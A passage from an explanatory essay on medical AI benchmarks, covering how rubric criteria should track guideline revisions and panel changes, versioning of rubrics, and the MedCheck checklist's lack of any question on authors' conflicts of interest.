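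Software shouldn't switch a citation to a newer version by itself. ACEP describes its 2024 policy as a revision of the 2015 one, but the new policy covers only patients who can have a clot removed mechanically. A program that replaced every 2015 citation with the latest version would attach the criterion about the first 3 hours to a policy on a different question.

A panel's members can change while the guideline's text stays the same, as when half the USPSTF's members were new in September 2026. The builder can search by issuing body to find the criteria that depend on such a panel, then watch for new versions. If the record also links to a list of panel members, the builder can search by name when someone's undeclared fees come to light. The date field shows which panel checks are older than the latest payment data.

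Correcting a rubric doesn't correct a model already trained on it. The builder should therefore number each edition of the rubric and record which models used it, so that people can tell which ones learned the old advice. The numbers also prevent false comparisons between scores from different editions. Answer A's score, for example, fell from 65% to 53% when the builder deleted one line, although the answer was the same.

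### MedCheck's questions about sources

MedCheck, a checklist of 46 questions about how a medical benchmark is designed, built, tested and maintained, could remind benchmark makers to do this. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025; final conference paper published July 2026) applied it to 56 benchmarks. A language model proposed a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each question, and three researchers reviewed and adjusted the scores.

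Several questions are about whether a benchmark relies on recognised medical sources such as guidelines, whether readers can trace its sources, and whether those sources are "authoritative and well-justified". Others are about whether anyone has validated the reference answers and whether there is a plan for updates and version control.

None of the 46 questions mentions conflicts of interest. A benchmark that took its stroke criteria from the 2013 policy could do well on all the questions about sources, because two national medical societies issued the policy and anyone could look it up. A guideline with conflicts of interest may even look safer when a respected organization issues it.

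Most of the 56 benchmarks were reasonably open about their data sources, but 45 (80%) had no clear maintenance plan. If nobody is responsible for updates, a criterion can keep rewarding a withdrawn recommendation for years, even if its source was originally sound. MedCheck would cover source screening better if it included a question on whether benchmark developers checked the interests of the people who wrote their sources and recorded the date of the check.
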